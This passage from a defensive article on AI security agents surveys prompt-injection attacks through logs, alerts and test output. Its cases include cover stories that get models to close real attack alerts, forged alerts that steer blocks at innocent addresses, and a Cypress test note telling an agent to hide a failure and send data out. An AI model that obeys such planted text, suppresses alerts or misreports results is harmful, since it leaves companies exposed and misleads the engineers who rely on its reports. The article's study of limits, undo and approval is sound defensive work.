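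Like the false diagnoses in AIOpsDoom, a cover story gives the model an explanation rather than an order, so it can still mislead a model that has been told to treat every field as untrusted data, as the model in this test was. A model that ignored every stated reason would raise an alarm each time engineers carried out urgent maintenance. Software could check the claimed maintenance job against the centre's own records, which the attacker can't write to.

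Failed attempts can reveal the attack. Gemini 4 labelled the event malicious in 81 percent of attempts. In LogJack, the test of planted commands in cloud logs, Shah found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged the planted text in 72 percent of runs and Claude Opus 4.6 in 80 percent. A security centre can treat such text as a sign of an attack, since customers have little reason to put instructions to an AI analyst in a browser name.

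### Alerts the model may not close

A model can dismiss many real attacks even when the logs contain no planted text. In one of Canale's simulations, conventional software detected 39 attacks, and Gemini 4 then reviewed every alert. Gemini 4 reduced false alarms from 32.7 to 3.3 a day, but it also closed all the alerts for 12 of the 39 attacks.

Letting the model act made this worse. In another simulation, software isolated a computer or account as soon as the model labelled an alert malicious with at least 80 percent confidence, and closed alerts that the model labelled benign. The software contained 17 attacks in a median of 8.9 minutes, while analysts who reviewed every alert contained 32 in a median of 28.7 minutes. The software also isolated about two harmless users or machines a day.

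Canale's remedy is to decide in advance which alerts the model may close. Rare, severe signals and alerts with a high risk score go straight to human analysts. The model can close any other alert only if it outputs a confidence of at least 90 percent. Conventional software calculates the risk score, partly by combining signals from linked accounts and machines, so one attack often raises several alerts.

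In the first three simulated periods, the software detected 127 attacks. Of these, 102 would have reached analysts whatever Gemini 4 decided, and the other 25 depended on the model but also got through to analysts. An attacker with four tries at a cover story tried to hide seven of those 25 and got Gemini 4 to close an alert in two cases, but both of those attacks had raised another alert that stayed open. In three new periods with no planted text, 4 of the 23 attacks that depended on Gemini 4 did not reach analysts. False alarms averaged 5.8 a day in both sets of periods. Without the model, the first set averaged 17.8 a day.

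This policy protects against attacks that the software already rates as serious. The confidence rule is less dependable because the model reports its own confidence. A small model that Canale trained for the same job stated 90 percent confidence in every answer, so the rule had no effect. The simulated company also had ideal records linking people, devices and services. In a real company with gaps in those records, fewer attacks might raise a second alert.

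### A decoy that assumes hostile logs

*Agentic Cloud Decoys* describes a system designed on the assumption that attackers write part of the telemetry. Its decoy is a storage folder in Amazon's cloud, containing invented files and named to suggest financial records. No employee has a reason to open the folder, so anyone who does is suspicious. When someone uses the decoy, an AI agent investigates and writes a report.

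The design separates the log fields that Amazon fills in (the time, network address, access key, account, folder, type of action and any error code) from those the visitor supplies (the file name and browser name). Software groups entries into one session if they have the same address, key, account and folder and are no more than 15 minutes apart. It ignores the visitor's text when grouping, so an intruder can't affect the result by choosing a particular file name.

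An intruder can still affect the system in other ways, such as by switching to another network address or waiting. In one of the ten test scenarios, the intruder listed the files and returned 20 minutes later to download one, and the system treated the two actions as unrelated incidents. It reconstructed the other nine scenarios completely, and the researchers found no unsupported claims in any report.

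These results are preliminary. The researchers wrote the scenarios and scored the reports themselves, did not compare the system with a simpler one, and left the names of the language models blank. They also give a time of four to five minutes from the first event to the finished report, including three minutes of waiting for the session to end, which is puzzling because the system is supposed to wait for 15 minutes without activity.

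None of the scenarios included planted text. The researchers propose a later test that would put instructions in file names and browser names, then measure separately whether the text appears in the report, whether the model follows it, and whether the agent makes a tool call it shouldn't. They also acknowledge that a decoy makes planting text easier. If the decoy accepts uploads, an intruder can plant text in file names, expecting a defender to read them.

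Conventional software, rather than the model, starts an investigation after every visit to the decoy, so a cover story about routine maintenance can't close the case before a report is written. The paper doesn't discuss this advantage against suppression. The story could still make the report misleading, and summaries were the easiest output to corrupt in Pandey and Bhujang's experiment. The centre could reduce that risk by sending analysts the list of Amazon's own fields with every report, so that they learn which account opened the decoy whatever the model writes.

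## Limits on what an alert can set off

Planted text will sometimes mislead a model, even if it is well trained and operators have marked every field. Operators can still limit what a misled model can do. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) describes a security system that does this. The system follows the pattern of OSSEC, the log-reading tool that Cid developed, and its descendant Wazuh.

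### A model that chooses from a list

Small programs on the company's computers send log entries to a central program called the manager, which groups related alerts into incidents. A language model reads each incident and returns an analysis and a list of intents, each with an action and a target. The model can choose only from a fixed set of actions: block a network address, end a process, quarantine a file, delete a file, disable a user account, or run a custom script from one of the manager's templates.

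The model selects an action and a target but never writes the command. If the action is to block an address, the manager checks that blocking is on the list of allowed actions and that the target is a correctly formatted network address. It inserts the address into a prepared command for the computer's operating system, then checks that the command uses only approved programs and contains no characters that could start another command. If every check passes, the small program on the computer runs the command.

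An attacker who misleads this model gains much less than one who misleads a coding agent that can use a command line. The agents in Tenet's tests could download and run a stranger's package, but nothing on this list installs software unless an administrator has prepared a script for it. The format check would also have kept Cid from making DenyHosts block "all", because "all" isn't a network address.

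These limits hold because the manager enforces them. Developers often write limits into an agent's instructions instead, where they work only if the model follows them. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study of such instruction files in which 84 to 96 percent of the security rules had no matching control in the surrounding software.

In *Rebooting Microreboot* (2026), AI agents build repairs from seven permitted kinds of step, and a conventional program checks each plan before it runs. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* describes agents that can only record requests for operations. A separate program with permission to perform the operations checks each request against limits and an approved list before carrying it out.

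### What the tests found

Koutidis and colleagues also placed a filter called NeMo Guardrails between the manager and the model. One extra model call checks the incident for planted instructions, and another checks the answer for personal data and details of the company's systems. The unprotected model recognised 25 percent of 200 attack texts. The filter raised this to 94.5 percent, with one false alarm in 1,000 harmless log lines, but it also raised the median time per call from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds. When the researchers added a small, fast model to decide which texts needed the full filter, the median fell to 0.18 seconds, but the system caught only 58 percent of the attacks.

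The 94.5 percent figure probably overstates the protection. The attack texts were jailbreak prompts from public collections, embedded in log entries. Most of these prompts ask a model for harmful content, which looks out of place in a log, unlike a false diagnosis or a cover story about maintenance. The detectors tested against AIOpsDoom missed most of the false diagnoses.

A person also needs to review blocked incidents. The filter returns a stock refusal for them, and the main model never receives them. If no one reviews them, an intruder could prevent any response to a real attack by adding an obvious injection to the evidence.

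The researchers then ran three simulated attacks against the whole system and held every proposed action for manual approval.

| Attack | Alerts | Proposed actions | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password guessing | 26 | 36 blocks of the attacker's address | None |
| Remote control of a computer | 14 | 1 order to end a process | Target taken from the wrong field |
| Misuse of a valid account | 14 | 4 blocks of the attacker's address | Account left enabled |

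Koutidis and colleagues count both errors as contained, because the format check would have rejected the misdirected order and the unnecessary blocks were permitted actions. That is fair if the concern is damage to the company's own systems, but the errors would also have benefited the intruders. The system would have taken no action against the intruder controlling a computer remotely, and the intruder with the valid account could have logged in again from another address.

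### Permitted actions against the wrong target

The list restricts the action much more than the target. Any correctly written network address passes the format check, including the address of the company's own DNS server. The paper says this check blocks actions that an attacker induces, but it does so only if the attacker's target is malformed. In the live test, the model chose the right address even for an alert that contained planted text, but the paper doesn't report a test with a forged alert that named an innocent address.

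Promptfoo's *Agent Over-Trigger Containment* describes a failure in AI agents that respond to security incidents. The agent isolates a machine or blocks a domain that appears only in the attacker's text, without looking for other evidence. The company's own security system then causes an outage.

A restriction can lead a model to replace a forbidden action with a permitted one aimed at the wrong target. In *Prompt Injection Evals*, Mikhalev (2026) gave six small models an email tool that accepted only addresses inside the company, and office tasks, some of which involved reports with planted instructions. No email left the company, but one model, IBM's Granite-4.0-1B, sent 17 emails to colleagues nobody had named. The software running the model let it write only permitted addresses, so when a report told it to copy in an outside auditor, it copied in somebody inside. When Mikhalev hid the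 restriction from the model, it tried 37 times to send emails outside, and the tool refused every time. The refusals were the better outcome, because a refused email leaves an error that someone can investigate, while an email to the wrong colleague looks like any other.

*ANI-Gamut* (2026), a small pilot with agents that configure networks, also supports limiting both an agent's surroundings and its list of actions. Giving the agent simpler, higher-level actions made it more reliable but didn't change the rate of collateral damage. The separation between customers' networks kept the damage from spreading, whatever actions the agent had. This evidence is weak because there were only 4 to 20 runs per condition.

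### One forged alert and five limits

Suppose the online shop uses the manager described above and lets it act without approval. A payment company confirms each payment by sending a web request to the shop. An attacker who can write to one of the shop's logs, as Koutidis and colleagues assume, forges entries showing a series of failed SSH logins from the payment company's address. The model's proposal to block the address passes every check, and the shop stops receiving payment confirmations until somebody finds the block.

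A protected list could cover the payment company, but not the shop's customers. The following limits don't depend on knowing the victim in advance.

**Independent confirmation.** Before blocking an address, the manager checks with the firewall whether that address completed any connections to the SSH port at the time of the alert. The firewall counts connections itself, so nothing the attacker writes in the log can change the result. The payment company has connected only to the web server, so the manager doesn't block it. The check delays the response to a real attack by perhaps a second.

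The check fails if the attacker creates real evidence. Many mobile phone customers share one network address, so an attacker on the same network can make genuine failed logins from that address, and the firewall will confirm them. The check also fails if the second source only repeats the first, as when Sentry's assistant passed on the advice in a false error report. Operators must also decide in advance what the manager should do if the firewall doesn't respond.

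**A cap on targets.** Suppose the attacker makes real failed logins from 500 such shared addresses. If the manager may block only 10 addresses an hour, most of the shop's customers keep their access, and the sudden excess of proposals can warn the staff. The cap doesn't slow the first 10 blocks, but the manager would need 20 hours to block a genuine attack from 200 addresses. An attacker can exploit this delay by using up the quota with decoys, much as Ptacek and Newsham's attacker filled a router's filter list. The design of Koutidis and colleagues limits actions per cycle and makes each rule wait before acting on the same target again, but the wait doesn't stop an attacker who names a new target each time.

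**Automatic expiry.** If each block ends after 30 minutes, 10 blocks an hour can block customers for at most 5 hours per hour, in total across all addresses. Without expiry, 240 addresses would be blocked after a day. Expiry also lowers amplification, because the attacker has to keep forging alerts to keep anyone out. It doesn't delay the response, but it lets a real password guesser resume every half hour. It doesn't help with actions that have no duration, such as deleting a file.

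**Tested undo.** When the staff discover the attack, they need a way to remove every block it caused without removing the justified ones. The manager's record of each command and the model's reasons for it makes this possible, but the staff can only find out whether it works by rehearsing it. Requiring undo doesn't delay reversible actions, but it rules out some irreversible ones, so the shop might quarantine files and never delete them automatically. Undo fails if nobody notices the mistake, and it can't bring back the orders lost in the meantime.

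**The system can require approval from a person who sees the raw record.** An engineer who reads the original log line will probably notice if the attacker put the payment company's address inside a username, but will not notice a perfect copy of a real entry. Reading the log also doesn't help when an attacker causes genuine failures from a shared address, because the record is accurate and the attack is real. Approval also takes the most time, from a minute during the day to perhaps half an hour at night.

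The shop would therefore do better to require approval for extending a block than for starting one. The software can impose the first 30 minutes by itself, which gives the engineer time to read the log.

### The Cypress experiment

In a second experiment, reported in *Cypress Failures Are Untrusted Input to the AI Agent Triaging Them*, Mikhalev (2026) examined how well such limits hold when a model is misled nearly every time. An AI agent read failed tests from Cypress, a tool that tests a website by operating it as a customer would, and wrote a summary for the developers.

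The site was supposed to shorten delivery notes to 40 characters. The test for this failed on one customer's 407-character note, and Cypress printed the whole note in its error message so that a developer could compare it with the expected text. The note began like an ordinary delivery instruction, but then contained requests for the AI agent to leave this failure out of the summary, send the details to an outside address, and call tools for screenshots and for running commands. Another request was for a message that would notify everyone in the chat channel and contain a link carrying data from the test run.

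Mikhalev ran the test 55 times between 8 and 29 November 2026 with three open models. One model acted on the note in 156 of 165 triages, and the other two did so in 12 and 9. The restrictions stopped every attempt.

The agent could read the test run only through one interface and could post one message through a separate program, the notifier. It held no credentials for Cypress, Slack or Kubernetes, so there were none to steal or misuse. A signed event started each triage, so a stranger could not start the agent with a forged message. The notifier's design file is named "the notifier writes the facts", which suggests that the model can't omit a failed test from the report.

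The result is good evidence that a system's safety is separate from its model's resistance to attack, since the same restrictions held for a model that obeyed the note 95 percent of the time and one that obeyed it 5 percent of the time. It is weaker evidence about other attacks, because every run used the same note and so tried the same few routes, and because Mikhalev designed both the attack and the defence for a demonstration system not used in production.

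The restrictions also did not stop the text from being passed on. The two more resistant models copied the note into nearly every summary they wrote. A developer would probably ignore it there, but another AI agent that reads the chat channel might act on it.

The agent can be restricted this tightly because it only has to read one test run and write one message. An operations agent that repairs servers has to change them, so its operators need a way to recover from bad changes.

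### Undo in STRATUS

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of agents that repair faults in cloud systems without human help. Two agents detect and diagnose faults and have read-only access. A third makes repairs, and a fourth undoes them. The system treats each repair as a transaction, which either succeeds as a whole or leaves no changes behind.

Before a repair, STRATUS records the state of the system and calculates how serious the fault is:

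severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × breaches of service guarantees + w₃ × unhealthy machines

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are positive numbers. The repair agent then runs at most 20 commands, and STRATUS calculates the severity again. If the severity is the same or lower, STRATUS keeps the repair. If it is higher, or the whole system has crashed, the undo agent reverses the commands, starting with the last. In one of the paper's examples, an upgrade raises the severity from 15 to 22 while programs restart, then lowers it to 11, so STRATUS keeps the upgrade. In another, the agent installs a faulty version, the severity reaches 30, and STRATUS returns the system to a severity of 15.

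Chen and colleagues prove that no finished repair can leave the severity above its starting value, because any repair that raises it gets reversed. The proof assumes that only one agent changes the system at a time and that undo restores the earlier state exactly. To make the second assumption realistic, STRATUS refuses commands that it can't reverse or replaces them with reversible ones. For example, when the agent asks to delete a file, STRATUS moves it to a backup volume.

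The approach made repairs more effective as well as safer. On two sets of test problems, STRATUS solved at least 1.5 times as many as earlier agents using the same models, largely because it could undo a failed repair and try another.

Customers still experience the severity of 30 until the repair is reversed. The proof covers only the state before and after each transaction.

A more serious weakness is that an outsider can influence the severity, because it depends partly on alerts. Suppose each alert counts as one point, the severity is 12, and a correct repair would lower it to 9. If an attacker triggers four more alerts during the repair, the severity ends at 13 and STRATUS reverses the repair.

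A harmful repair can pass even more easily. If the agent follows AIOpsDoom's advice and adds a malicious package source, the burst of requests that set off the alert still ends by itself. The alert clears, so the severity falls and the repair appears to have worked. Adding a package source doesn't break anything that the formula measures. The rule would protect the shop from a repair that crashes its website, but not from one that lets an intruder in.

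Some effects can't be undone. *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta*, a set of UT Austin lecture slides, notes that "disclosure has no undo." If a malicious package has sent the shop's passwords to an attacker, removing the package doesn't make them secret again. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study in which queuing outgoing actions until they passed a check reduced irreversible mistakes. The queue delays each action, but it can help prevent harm that can't be reversed later.

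The model's memory may also need to be reset. To save time, the computer that runs a model stores the results of processing earlier text. Shah and Kathrotia report tests in which these stored results changed a later protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, even after a developer had removed an abandoned step from the model's input. Rebuilding the stored results solved the problem every time. An operator who reverses a bad repair and lets the same agent try again should therefore start it afresh, because the planted text may otherwise influence the second attempt.

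STRATUS is a research system, and evidence from live use is scarce. The survey *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) found that evidence for rollback and similar safeguards in AI agents came mainly from code repositories and test systems.

### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

A different approach is to keep untrusted text from determining which actions an agent takes. In CaMeL, the Google DeepMind prototype described earlier, one model plans the tool calls without seeing the untrusted text, and conventional software checks each call against fixed rules.

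In the payment example, the operator asks the system to block addresses used to guess passwords. The planning model writes a program that fetches the failed logins, extracts the addresses and blocks them. A rule might let the program include an address from a log in a report, but block that address only if the firewall's count confirms it. The forged entry can supply an address, but it can't add a step to the program or remove the check.

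This design suits diagnosis as poorly as it suits debugging. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026), by a developer of Kiro, AWS's coding product, describes triage as knowing which five of five hundred questions to ask first, since each result determines the next query.

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) gives a more general version of this objection. A developer can write a security policy for an ordinary program because its behaviour is known. An agent's user describes a task in everyday language, often incompletely, and the model works out the steps as it goes. Another model could draft a policy for each task, but a precise policy would require it to read the agent's material, including the untrusted text.

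Labels of origin also spread when an agent summarises its sources. Shah and Kathrotia point out that if a summary inherits the lowest level of trust among its sources, a single untrusted line makes the whole summary untrusted. In an investigation of web server logs, everything the agent knows soon becomes untrusted. Strict rules would then forbid every repair, and the operators would probably relax them. Developers can slow the spread by summarising trusted and untrusted material separately, or by tracking the origin of each claim. Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta* found that no mainstream agent software had adopted CaMeL, and these difficulties may help explain why.

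The objection is strong against putting a whole investigation under fixed rules, but much weaker against putting only the repair under them. An agent that can only read data can be allowed to investigate freely. The repair is often routine. As Chen and colleagues note, engineers can often end an outage without knowing its cause, by restarting a program, reversing a recent change or moving work to a healthy machine. Those actions fit on a short list, and software can check each one against data that an outsider can't write. The list won't cover every fault. Koutidis and colleagues acknowledge that their list favours containing an attack, and that patches or changes to settings would need either a longer list or a person's approval.

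Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", also from 2025, specifies when an agent needs supervision but does not prescribe a design. It considers whether the agent reads untrustworthy input, has access to sensitive systems or private data, and can change things or communicate with the outside. An agent may have two of these properties, but if it needs all three, the rule requires a person to supervise it, according to manveerc's *The Prompt Injection Problem*. The rule rests on the view that prompt injection is "a fundamental, unsolved weakness in all LLMs", as quoted in the blog post *Agents Rule of Two* (2025).

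An agent that reads web logs and repairs servers has all three properties. Its operators can remove its ability to make changes, or they can give it only numbers and fixed codes instead of visitors' text. Outsiders can still influence those numbers, as they can with an autoscaler.

The rule is easy to apply, but two properties can be enough to cause harm. Fail2ban reads text from strangers and changes the firewall, so it can lock out an office without access to any private data. If the firewall counts as a sensitive system, the rule requires a person to supervise a tool designed to act unattended. The rule is most useful for protecting secrets and less useful for judging how much damage a permitted change can do.

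### What slower responses cost

Waiting for a person to approve a response can also do harm, because faults continue and intruders keep working in the meantime. A shop that takes 10 orders a minute loses 200 orders if the wait extends an outage by 20 minutes. In Canale's simulation, software that acted on the model's verdict was about three times as fast as the analysts but contained only about half as many attacks.

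AI agents can shorten investigations. Somarouthu describes an alarm that went off at 2:33 on a Sunday morning because a model had stopped partway through its answers. The agent delivered a diagnosis 13 minutes and 35 seconds later, and the engineer on call only had to read it and choose the next step. *How we cut CI failure triage from hours to minutes using AI* (Lustosa, 2026) describes Monday mornings at Red Hat with 80 failed software builds to examine, each with a log of up to 50,000 lines. An AI tool cut that work from hours to minutes.

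Both accounts come from people who worked on the tools, and neither describes a controlled comparison. But they suggest that much of the time goes into finding the cause. At Kiro, 96.9 percent of the agent's tool calls only read data, and an engineer still made the decision. A company can therefore get much of the speedup without letting an agent change anything, but false diagnoses remain a risk.

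Automatic changes are easiest to justify for ordinary faults, where the time saved may outweigh a few mistakes. Suppose software handles 100 alerts and each correct response saves 20 minutes. If 95 are correct, it saves 1,900 minutes. If each of the 5 mistakes wastes an hour, the net saving is still 1,600 minutes. This calculation assumes that mistakes happen at a steady rate, but an attacker who can cause them at will needs only 27 more to cancel the benefit. A cap on automatic actions limits the loss from an attack while keeping the benefit on ordinary days.

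Requiring human approval for every action is unrealistic because there are too many alerts. Koutidis and colleagues cite field studies which found that the great majority of alerts in security centres are false or unimportant. Their own system proposed 41 actions for 54 alerts. At that rate, staff at a centre with 1,000 alerts a day would have to review about 760 proposals, which would take more than 12 hours at one minute each. People who approve that many requests will stop reading them carefully. The UT Austin slides list common misunderstandings of agent safety, including the belief that a permission prompt prevents harm as long as someone sees it.

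Some of this work is avoidable. In the live test, 36 of the 41 proposals were to block the same address, and a reviewer could have decided on them all at once. Operators can also require approval only for actions they can't reverse, such as deleting a file or sending data outside the company, and let reversible changes run without it, within a cap.

Poorly placed limits can prolong an attack. Willison (2026) describes a case in which a safety check on Claude let a malicious process start, then blocked Claude's command to stop it after Claude had detected the compromise. Exempting all commands that stop something would be unsafe, because an attacker could use the exemption to shut down the shop's website. Willison agrees with the researcher who found the problem that such agents should run in an isolated environment, with restricted network access and no passwords or keys within reach. A process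 that gets past the check then has little to steal, and an engineer can shut down the whole environment from outside without the agent's help.
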